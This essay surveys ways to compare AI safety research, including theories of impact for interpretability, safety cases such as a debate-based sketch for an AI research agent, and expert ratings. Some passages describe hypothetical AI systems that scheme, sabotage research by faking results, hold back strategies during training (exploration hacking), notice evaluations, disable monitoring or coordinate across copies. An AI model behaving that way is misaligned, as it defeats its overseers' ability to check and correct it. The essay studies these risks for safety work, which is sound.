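Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* in 2022. Nanda counted 19 reasons why the research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, though the list has 20 entries. Some resemble the chain above, such as checking a finished model for deception. Others depend on how people use the research. For example, regulators could write better rules if companies had tools for inspecting their models, and rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. In one entry, Nanda questions whether the field needs a theory of impact at all, since it's hard to see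 how understanding these systems could fail to help.

The list revealed a disagreement among supporters of interpretability about when to use the tools. Nanda wanted to use them on finished models, because a model gets no feedback on how its internal reasoning looks and so would have difficulty disguising it. Using a tool during training might teach the model to get around it. Others in a discussion group that rated the entries took the opposite view.

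Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was among those who preferred to use the tools in training, and he explained why in the comments on Nanda's list. If an audit finds that a model is safe, the developer could have skipped the audit. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the developer holds the model back and a less careful competitor releases something similar. The audit could still gain time by persuading other people of the danger, but only if they were unsure beforehand, the tools convinced most of them, and the extra time changed the outcome. Using the tools in training requires fewer conditions, only that the model would otherwise have become deceptive and that the tools prevent it.

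Shah acknowledged that the probability of each link matters as well as the number of links. Three independent links with a 90% chance each will all hold 73% of the time, while two with a 60% chance each will both hold only 36% of the time. A year later Shah added that the comment had undersold auditing. The first version of the chain had left out the possibility that competitors may feel less pressure to race against a developer they know to be careful.

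### A standard form for papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that researchers fill in an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions for their safety papers. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Some questions need short answers, such as which hazards the work affects and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Eight are boxes to tick, mostly for possible weaknesses. Six of the 15 concern whether the work also makes AI more capable in general, and one of these asks how the work could bring the risks closer.

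The answers aren't combined into a score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer determines whether a paper is relevant. One box covers two quite different gaps, and either is enough to tick it. A result may rest on strong theoretical assumptions, or nobody may have demonstrated it on leading models. The theorist would tick the box for the first reason, and the researchers who found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small would have to tick it for the second.

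Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against demanding a direct causal link between research and the prevention of a particular disaster. Accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, some of which reinforce each other. Their running example is anomaly detection, the spotting of inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before. Better detectors might not prevent any one accident a researcher could describe in advance, but they could still add a layer of defence, reduce false alarms for operators, and be ready for regulators to require after a crisis.

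This objection to the five-step table is fair, but accepting indirect routes makes theory-of-impact statements less useful for choosing between projects, because researchers can claim that almost any safety work improves the field's understanding or its safety culture.

### The Shallow Review's entries

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) applies a similar format to the whole field. It divides the research into about 70 agendas, many of them narrower than the four compared here. A typical entry gives a theory of change, along with the reviewers' best guesses about which standard alignment problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded and how difficult it assumes alignment to be. The most pessimistic assumption is that AI systems commonly seek power and can hide their intentions from the start. The entries for agent foundations and for *Inference-time: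 Steering* give very different theories of change.

| | Agent foundations | Steering a model while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Making ideas such as agency and optimisation precise | Changing a model's internal activity or word probabilities without retraining it |
| Theory of change | Understand agents in general, find out what is impossible and what is necessary, and eventually design systems that stay safe | Today's language models don't seem very dangerous and progress is smooth, so shaping their behaviour may be enough |
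| Standard problems | Human values are hard to specify; AI systems tend to resist correction; goals learned in training may go wrong in new situations | None listed |
| Assumed difficulty | Worst case | Average case |

The agent foundations entry gives a recognisable chain of steps, but it uses the word "eventually" instead of explaining the hardest one, getting from theorems to a working system. The steering entry is mostly a list of assumptions, including that models don't develop goals of their own in training and that deceiving people at the first attempt is hard. Stating these openly is admirable, but the reviewers give the same theory of change for a whole group of methods that adjust a model's outputs, so that theory can't help anyone choose between them.

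Assumptions also differ within each of the four agendas. In interpretability, according to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, reverse-engineering a network targets the worst case, while sparse autoencoders target the average case. In scalable oversight, the review lists debate under the worst case and training strong models on weak models' answers under the average case. Two projects in the same agenda can therefore report the same kind of score while targeting different cases.

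The list of problems is useful for finding gaps. The review's page on *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, and only six that might help with AI systems' resistance to correction. These counts don't measure effort, since the reviewers estimate that one agenda has three full-time researchers and another has 100 to 200. The page describes the list as one particular view of the field.

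Some work hardly fits the categories. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that tests of what models can and will do help with none of the standard problems. It calls them "a barometer for risk" and says that governments can't regulate without them. Much of the value of red-teaming similarly depends on what developers and regulators do with the results.

### The case against most theories of impact for interpretability

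In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list and rejected most of it, for three general reasons:

- There is usually a more direct way to reach the same goal. Developers who want to know whether a model is deceptive can question it, attack it or read its written reasoning. People who want companies to cooperate can work on governance.
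- Interpretability researchers pursue too many goals at once, and would do better to pursue each one separately.
- The research could do harm. Knowing how networks work may help people build more capable ones, and an impressive diagram can make developers feel more in control than they are.

Segerie was especially doubtful about auditing for deception, which the discussion group had rated second. One plan was to list every feature inside a model and look for dangerous ones. But a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. A deceptive model also needn't be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. If it has never had a chance to seize power, it may not have planned to.

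Richard Ngo replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, an early version of his objection to progress metrics. He thought alignment researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and too little following up work that gave them useful feedback. Segerie answered that this proves too much, and that people still have to examine the particular strengths and weaknesses of each agenda. This is a good answer from a funder's point of view, because even if Ngo is right that a field without a convincing chain may still be worth funding, the same argument could be made for several fields, and the funder can't afford them all.

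Other replies were more specific. Shah saw interpretability as a way to create new options for other safety methods. For example, two AIs in a debate might be able to criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Segerie had quoted Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. Hubinger replied that the alternatives looked even harder, because a model need not write down its deception in a form that people can read. Another reader pointed out that much of the post showed only that existing work was unimpressive, which better work could fix.

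Later results support both sides. Prompting did better than interpretability tools at steering models and on AuditBench, as Segerie would have expected.

On the other hand, interpretability tools were important in finding the secret goal in the best-known auditing game. Anthropic's auditors also use them to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express, and that therefore can't be found by reading its written reasoning. This is close to the situation Hubinger described.

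In a later review of the post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect but thought its advice on priorities still held. Interpretability looked more promising to Segerie by then, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model's internal activity. The argument from sparse autoencoders now looks weak, given their poor results against simpler tools. The case for interpretability has probably improved since 2023, but more because of auditing than because of sparse autoencoders or steering.

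### Disagreement about the threat

Even two complete and honest chains may be impossible to rank because they start from different ideas of what will go wrong. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and 2024 how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and which research would help most. Seven at least partly accepted the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes control, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, institutional collapse or a gradual loss of human power. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, where Soares worked, so the real range of opinion may be wider.

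Both chains in the first table assume the danger comes from the AI system itself. If the greater danger is that people gradually hand over their decisions to obedient machines, neither the audit nor the off switch would reduce it much. Similarly, of the Shallow Review's two entries, steering may be enough if its assumptions are true, and the theory of agents may be needed if they are false. A funder who knows only each project's assumptions still has to judge how likely they are to be true.

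### Long lists and late reasons

A long list of possible benefits is also hard to argue against. If each of Nanda's 20 entries had only a 10% chance of being right, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 88%:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The chances aren't independent, though, because most of the entries require interpretability to work well on advanced models. If there is a 20% chance of that, the entries that depend on it have at most a 20% chance between them, however many there are. This shared requirement is harder to see in a list than in a chain. Nanda warned readers that some entries overlapped and that the post had taken only one to three hours to write. Nanda later defended having several theories in mind as safer than relying on "a specific and fragile theory of change". That is sensible for a researcher choosing what to try next, but a critic who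 refutes one reason still has 19 others to address.

People also tend to write these statements after they have chosen their work. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop session meant to help participants work out what they were aiming for and why. Many of them were already excited about studying the inside of models. Segerie admitted taking up interpretability in much the same way, to use a background in mathematics. At one training programme that year, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. An organiser replied that the projects were for learning engineering skills, so they are weak evidence of what the students thought would reduce risk.

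A reason found after a project was chosen can still be a good one. But it is weaker evidence of the project's value than a reason that led someone to choose that project over another, because the writer was looking for an argument that would justify the project.

Making the statements compulsory doesn't solve this. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required papers to include a statement of their broader impact, covering both harms and benefits. The organisers replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. Ashurst and colleagues collected the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and concluded that such a requirement needs the right incentives and clear guidance. An author whose paper will be judged on its technical results has little reason to spend a week looking for the weakest step in its theory of impact.

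Having outsiders write the statements avoids some of the self-justification but introduces other errors. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the 2025 review, found that the titles of its three listed papers didn't exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique that seemed to be invented, with a placeholder where the link should have been. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors. The reviewers had used one to process their sources, and have since corrected the titles and removed the critique.

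### Results that would end a project

The most useful part of a theory of impact may be a statement of what result would make the researchers stop, but few include one. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to asking for this when they suggest in their guidance that authors say what would change their minds. Such a statement would help with the problem of researchers who can always meet a standard they set for themselves.

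One commenter on Segerie's post set out what mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model from its smallest parts upwards, would have to achieve. Researchers should be able to pick parts of a model at random and explain almost all of them, well enough to build a model that performs as well as the original would have with 90% of its training. The commenter thought existing explanations fell far short of this, even for parts researchers had picked because they were easy. Others may think this standard too strict, but it has the merit that a project could fail it.

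Each chain in the first table could include a condition for stopping, set at or before its weakest step. The interpretability team might agree to stop if, after three years, auditors using its method found no more hidden goals than auditors without it. The theorist might stop if someone proved that no agent with limited computing power could meet the axioms, even approximately. A funder could use these conditions to decide when to move money elsewhere, but not to judge which project is better.

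Such a promise is more useful if it is made before the results are known. The disagreement between Google DeepMind's team and Marks over sparse autoencoders would have been easier to judge if they had agreed, before the harmful-intent test, what a bad result would mean.

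## Contributions to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a given use. It starts from a decision about that system, whereas a theory of impact starts from a research project and works forward to the harm it might prevent. If researchers could agree on what a safety case for an advanced AI must contain, a funder could value each result by how much of the argument it supplies, even when results are measured in different units.

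### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case splits a top claim, such as "this AI agent will not sabotage the research we give it", into subclaims that together would make it true. The splitting continues until each subclaim is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a survey of experts. At each split, an argument explains why the smaller claims are enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a piece of evidence if true.

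The four invented results could all appear in one safety case for a research agent.

| Subclaim about the agent | Invented result | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Its work on this task has no hidden purpose | Explanation scoring 0.8 | The unexplained part, and other tasks |
| Its supervisors can recognise bad work | Half the gap recovered | Work that no expert can mark |
| It won't resist an operator who switches it off | Theorem about an idealised agent | Evidence that this agent meets the axioms |
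| Outsiders can't trick it into sabotage | 1,000 attacks withstood | Stronger and more varied attacks |

Nobody has to convert the 0.8 into an attack success rate to fill in this table, and the last column gives each team a next step. But the table doesn't show which missing piece matters most.

Nobody can yet complete such a case for a highly capable system, so researchers write safety-case sketches, in which some of the evidence is hypothetical or missing. UK AISI's alignment team plans its research around these sketches. It sketches a case, looks for gaps, and tries to fund specialists from fields such as theoretical computer science to fill them.

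### Nuclear safety cases

In Britain, nobody can operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, describes the case as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. At the design stage the case is mostly a statement of intentions, but for an operating plant it needs developed arguments and evidence. The operator must build the case, and ONR sets numerical targets for the frequency of faults and the radiation doses and risks that result.

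A case of this kind can quantify a contribution. Suppose a plant loses its power supply once every ten years, and an accident follows only if two independent pumps then both fail, each with a chance of 1 in 100. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or one in 100,000 years. An engineer who halves one pump's chance of failure also halves the accident rate, so the improvement has a value in the same unit as the top claim. Engineers can calculate this because they have an accepted physical account of what happens when cooling stops and long records of how often pumps fail.

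Risk estimates carry less weight in US nuclear regulation than outsiders sometimes suppose. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a post about AI safety, reports that designers of new US reactors must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. A paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats that figure as a subsidiary goal and includes guidance that safety goals are not meant for deciding specific licences. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) add in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the commission never relies on risk estimates alone. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that the estimates were much lower than the historical rate of major accidents, and that the models hadn't predicted the accident. One commissioner thought the first complaint was too simple and the second was based on a misunderstanding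 of what the models were for.

AI developers have no equivalent of either the physics or the numerical targets. They can't even roughly estimate how much a better oversight method would reduce the chance of sabotage, because no accepted theory connects the two. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* concludes that robust safety cases for advanced AI are, for now, "hypothetical objects".

### The debate sketch

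The sketch by Buhl and colleagues was the first detailed attempt at a case that an AI is aligned, rather than too weak or too well guarded to do serious harm. In their scenario, a company uses an agent slightly more capable than humans to do AI research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing work that would take people a week or two, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

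The company trains the agent through debate, which rewards whichever side convinces the judge. Four claims then have to hold.

| Claim | Main evidence needed | State of the evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | Proof that good play is computationally feasible; signs that the agent hasn't held back in training | Nobody knows how to rule out holding back |
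| 2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time | Proof about the debate rules; tests of human judges | Proof still to come; one box left blank |
| 3. The agent stays about as accurate in use | Continued training while it works | Fairly simple if the company can afford a few errors |
| 4. A few errors can't cause a disaster | Estimates of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and how many the agent could take | Depends on limits on what the agent can do |

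The largest gap is in claim 1. An agent might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its rewards would then level off as if it had learned to play as well as possible. Interpretability could help show which had happened. Another idea is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's rewards don't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back.

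Nobody can check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues approach claim 2 by comparing debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. A real debate follows only one path, which gives some evidence about the full process, as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about who is better. A theorem would have to show that the debate reaches nearly the same answer as the full process.

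The full process also has to reach the truth, which depends partly on the judges. Oversight experiments can provide evidence about them, since researchers can compare their judgements with the right answers on mathematical questions and look for known biases on others. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Even good judges may not be enough, because some sound research decisions rest on experience that is hard to set out as a chain of reasons. A dishonest debater might also change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, and judges who see only the last step would miss the change.

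Red-teaming has a smaller part, as evidence that the list of possible failures is complete. The argument does not depend on the theorist's result about how an idealised agent responds to an off switch, since the theorem the sketch needs comes from the study of computation and games.

### Asymptotic guarantees

The proof behind claim 2 would be part of what UK AISI calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training has enough of everything it needs, such as time, network capacity and good human judgements. Separate evidence has to show that the real training came close enough to these conditions. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) places this approach between testing alone, which can't cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a model never gives an unsafe output, which looks too hard.

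Suppose the guarantee limits errors to 1%, each run involves 1,000 actions, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors are random and independent, a run at that limit will contain about ten, and the chance of 30 or more is roughly one in five million. But an agent that could choose when to fail might behave perfectly in 999 runs and take 30 bad actions in the next. Its error rate over the million actions would be 0.003%, far below the limit.

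Buhl and colleagues guard against some of this by assuming that every error is as harmful as possible and relying on continued training to keep the error rate down within each run. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building up sabotage over several runs, though they acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

These precautions only help when causing harm requires many bad actions. If one wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, claim 4 is false and claim 3 loses its support, because retraining the agent afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that this is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, in careful conditions, could do alignment research that helps with later ones.

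They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques", and that developers need much better ones before relying on it. They still found the exercise worthwhile because it gave them a list of research problems, which became the basis of the institute's alignment agenda.

### The value of filling one gap

In June 2025, a month after the sketch appeared, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) supplied the main proof the sketch lacked. In this form of debate, one AI (the prover) breaks its answer into subclaims, and another (the estimator) assigns a probability to each. The paper proves that an honest prover can win if it can break the problem down stably, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its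 opponent. If the breakdown isn't stable, the method rejects the argument whether or not it is true.

This is clear progress by the sketch's standard. It addresses the obfuscated arguments problem and leaves the narrower question of how often real research problems have a stable breakdown.

It is harder to say how much progress the theorem represents. Suppose the case needs only claims 1 and 2, the two are independent, and the theorem raises confidence in claim 2 from 50% to 90%. If confidence in claim 1 is already 90%, overall confidence rises from 45% to 81%, a gain of 36 points. If exploration hacking is still unsolved and confidence in claim 1 is only 10%, overall confidence rises from 5% to 9%, a gain of 4 points. Whoever later raised confidence in claim 1 to 90% would then appear to contribute 72 points, even though the theorem was just as necessary.

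A funder can partly avoid this by asking what a finished safety case would need, regardless of the order in which the pieces arrive. But the funder then has to choose a case. A developer with a weaker model might argue that the model is incapable of serious harm. Capability tests would provide most of the evidence for that argument, and the theorem about debate would not contribute to it.

One reader of UK AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work, and pointed out that someone who started from, say, learning from human feedback would frame the problems differently. But the reader was glad that some of the problems on the debate list would be worth solving anyway. Pfau similarly expects that many of the same subproblems would remain if another oversight method replaced debate. If that's right, work on problems such as exploration hacking is more likely to be useful than work on the details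 of any one debate protocol, because those problems appear in more than one safety case sketch.

### Trading zones

*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* recommends safety cases for a different reason: they could help groups with different standards work together. The post borrows the idea of a trading zone from Peter Galison's work on the history of physics. In a trading zone, separate scientific cultures exchange ideas for a shared purpose without merging or agreeing on what good work is.

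The post's main example is the development of radio transmitters in the Second World War. For physicists the transmitter was an application of electrodynamics, for engineers it was a problem of inputs and outputs, and for governments it was a means of winning the war. The post calls the transmitter a boundary object, because each group could use it in its own way but it was definite enough for all of them to discuss. The physicists gave the engineers theory for designing circuits and picked up their habit of thinking in terms of inputs and outputs, which later influenced quantum electrodynamics.

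A safety case might work in the same way. Applied researchers would try to build one from tests, basic researchers would look for research questions in its gaps, and policymakers would write requirements for it into law. It seems plausible that the four agendas could cooperate this way without a common standard, and the debate sketch already includes work from several of them in one argument.

Cooperation doesn't require measuring contributions. The physicists and engineers never had to decide which group had done more. Anyone could also switch on a transmitter to see whether it worked, but AI researchers have no such test. If a safety case for an advanced AI has a hidden flaw, people may discover it only when the system causes harm.

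A funder might still use safety cases as a filter, and drop projects that fill no gap in any plausible sketch. But the post describes much of interpretability as easy for applied researchers to understand, and agent foundations as largely opaque to them, so a theorem may seem to fill no gap only because nobody has explained it in terms they understand.

### Criticism from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have taken up the idea of a safety case without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin by listing hazards, then remove or reduce each one, and keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly defend a finished model at release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because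 of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step in that process.

They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack, without the argument that should connect them. Another framework counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, so it is unclear whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard before it causes harm on that scale. The danger is "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve what the developer was going to do anyway.

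Omissions in a safety case affect which research gets credit. A case that starts at release can give little credit to an earlier decision to keep information about weapons out of the training data. If nobody has listed a hazard, the case has no subclaims about it, and research on that hazard seems to fill no gap.

The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it covers training as well as use and names three threats (sabotage, malicious code and escape), but it works through only sabotage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly found that an argument that an AI is incapable of scheming did not begin from a list of hazards. The wider case in that paper addresses this by dividing the argument by the ways harm could occur.

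Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They answer that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides may disagree more about current AI safety cases than about the method.

### Claims too vague to check

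Ajeya Cotra, who first proposed sandwiching and now works at the evaluation group METR, also wants more evidence before more verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly. In Cotra's view, no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

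Valuing research by the gaps it fills in a safety case doesn't work if the case's claims are vague. If a company says only that its model is well aligned, almost any favourable result seems to support the claim and no single result could refute it. A claim that the model tries to disable its monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks would be much more useful, because people could work out what evidence it needs.

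Cotra would like independent investigators to form their own hypotheses about risk and look for evidence, instead of checking a company's structured argument. They should publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Competing companies could then copy methods that work, and outsiders could judge whether the investigators did good work. Investigators working this way may also find a danger that no sketch includes, and a funder who paid only for missing pieces of existing sketches would have no reason to support them.

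### Ten tests with one shared assumption

Sound evidence for precise claims can still mislead when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and an unsafe one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes ten of them with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten passes therefore favour safety by 1,024 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case an unsafe model passes every one. The assumption might be that the model can't tell it is being tested. The ratio becomes

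1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 9.9

For someone who began with even odds that the model was safe, the chance that it is unsafe is about 9%, rather than the 0.1% it had seemed to be. The same formula shows what different kinds of further research would add.

| Evidence | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 1,024 to 1 |
| Ten tests with a 10% chance of a shared failure | 9.9 to 1 |
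| 100 such tests | 10 to 1 |
| Ten such tests and one that doesn't need the assumption | 19.8 to 1 |
| Ten such tests, after research cuts the chance of a shared failure to 1% | 91 to 1 |

Ninety more tests of the same kind add almost nothing, while one test based on a different assumption doubles the odds. Research on the assumption itself helps most, although it might not produce a test score. A result's contribution therefore depends on which assumptions it shares with the other evidence, and its score doesn't measure that.

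Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error: studies may use the same methods and assumptions, human reviewers may have the same biases, and AI systems that do the research may have had the same training. Some shared sources of error are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others aren't. They can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, that would undermine every paper that assumed it couldn't, all at once.

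Debate doesn't solve this problem. Current protocols break an answer into steps that follow logically from one another, and they have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities that depend on each other. So developers can't yet use debate, the method that the debate sketch relies on, to assess a whole safety case.

### Bayesian networks

Safety engineers have worked on combining evidence for decades. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, and shows how much the overall confidence depends on how they are combined.

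| Relationship between the subclaims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All three are needed, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | At least 55% |
| All three are needed, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| The strongest covers everything the other two cover | 90% |
| Any one would be enough, and the doubts are independent | 99.7% |

Confidence in an argument can fall quickly when every step is needed. In one example that Bloomfield and Rushby re-examine, a developer has to detect a new kind of cyber attack, update its safety case within five days, and take the AI offline within a day if the case no longer holds. Confidence in the three steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, so confidence that all three will happen is about 22%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which also examines part of a case about cyber misuse, suggests that high confidence would be even harder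 to reach for a complete case, though several different arguments for the same claim might make it easier.

Averaging confidence across subclaims would hide the weak ones. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this example contrived, because smaller pieces of evidence should each inspire less confidence. But a funder who counted papers would have the same problem, since one result can easily become several papers.

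A Bayesian network deals with shared doubts more directly. It is a diagram in which each uncertain statement is a point, arrows show which statements depend on which, and a table gives the probabilities for each statement. The calculation with ten tests is a very small Bayesian network, with arrows running to every test from "the model is safe" and "the shared assumption holds".

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers test a program using an oracle, a tool that decides whether each output is right. Both come from the same specification, so an error in it can make them wrong together. With the probabilities in the example, an incorrect program passes 33% of the time. That falls to 13% if engineers must first check that the specification is easy to test. An AI developer who trains and tests a model using the same definition of honesty has a similar problem, and could look for a similar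 check.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, used a network to study an argument that combined testing with a formal check of the software. In one fairly realistic example, adding the second kind of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third. Surprisingly, in other cases an entirely favourable second result lowered overall confidence. For instance, a suspiciously clean result might make it seem more likely that the test was broken. They don't say whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

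The main weakness is that people have to supply the arrows and the probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that theirs were "plucked from the air", and say that no automatic method can turn a safety case into a network, because the case doesn't record how its subclaims depend on one another. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) offers separate rules for independent and overlapping evidence, but someone still has to decide which rule applies. A network also can't include shared assumptions that nobody has noticed, which are the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

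Estimating the chance of a shared failure can still show experts where they disagree. If one expert puts it at 10% and another at 1%, the same ten passed tests favour safety by about 10 to 1 for the first and 91 to 1 for the second. More tests of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so they would do better to investigate how likely a shared failure is.

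## Estimates of risk reduction

Researchers in all four agendas hope to make a catastrophe less likely, so a funder could try to estimate that effect directly. This is the only one of the four proposed yardsticks that has a true common unit. If one project would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and another by half a point, the first reduces risk four times as much, even if one team reports a faithfulness score and the other an attack success rate.

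### Calculating a reduction in risk

The value of a piece of research depends on what turns out to be dangerous about advanced AI, so an estimate has to cover several scenarios. For each one, someone estimates how likely the scenario is, how high the risk would be without the work, and how high it would be with it:

risk reduction = sum over all scenarios of [probability of the scenario × (risk without the work − risk with the work)]

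Suppose misaligned AI systems either misbehave in ways that people can see or behave well until they can do serious harm. The table shows one funder's guesses of risk reduction, in percentage points.

| | Cut in risk if misalignment is visible | Cut if it is hidden | Expected cut, 80% chance of visible | Expected cut, 20% chance of visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
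| Interpretability | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.24 |

If misalignment has an 80% chance of being visible, red-teaming's expected cut in risk is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 1.62 points. Its expected cut is much larger than the other agenda's if misalignment will probably be visible, and much smaller if it probably won't be. The two cuts are equal, at 0.93 points, when the chance of visible misalignment is about 44%.

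The theorem about an idealised agent has no score, but its effect on risk can still be estimated. If there is a 5% chance that real systems will resemble the agent, and the theorem would then cut the risk by 10 percentage points, its expected risk reduction is half a percentage point.

But the red-teamer and the interpretability researcher can both apply the formula correctly and still disagree, because the first expects visible failures and the second expects hidden ones. If they accept the other four numbers, they only have to settle whether the chance of visible failures is above or below 44%. That threshold would rise to 62% if interpretability cut the risk in the hidden scenario by 3 points instead of 1.5.

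Averaging opinions doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on who is on the panel. If half of a panel puts the chance at 80% and half at 20%, the average is 50%, and red-teaming comes out ahead, 1.05 points to 0.85. If two-thirds of the panel say 20%, the average falls to 40%, and interpretability comes out ahead, 0.98 to 0.86.

### Ratings of research areas

Most attempts to rank research by its effect on risk have used ratings instead of probabilities. In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they help prevent an existential catastrophe. Interpretability got 8, agent foundations got 3, and learning people's preferences got 1. He didn't rate scalable oversight or red-teaming.

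Critch called the marks "entirely subjective", and they reflect his view of the danger. He thought that aligning one AI with one person would not be enough to keep a society full of AI systems safe. He also thought that technical researchers help most by showing that demands on AI companies are feasible, so that governments can make those demands and companies can't call them impossible. Interpretability does well by this standard because people already want AI systems to be understandable. Someone who values interpretability only as a way to catch a deceptive model might give it a very different mark, or the same mark for an unrelated reason.

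He also gave agent foundations 8 out of 10 for educational value, the highest mark of any area, because its researchers question assumptions that others take for granted. A funder who counted educational value as a benefit would rank the area much higher.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked many more people. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded. Each respondent rated only areas they knew about, by agreeing or disagreeing with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

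- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
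|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related traits | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and similar attacks | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 4 |
| Embedded agency (a topic in agent foundations) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

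Interpretability appears both near the top and at the bottom of this table, so a single score for the whole agenda would hide much of the variation within it. Circuit analysis, which faithfulness scores are meant to assess, also had the second-largest disagreement among raters of any area in the survey.

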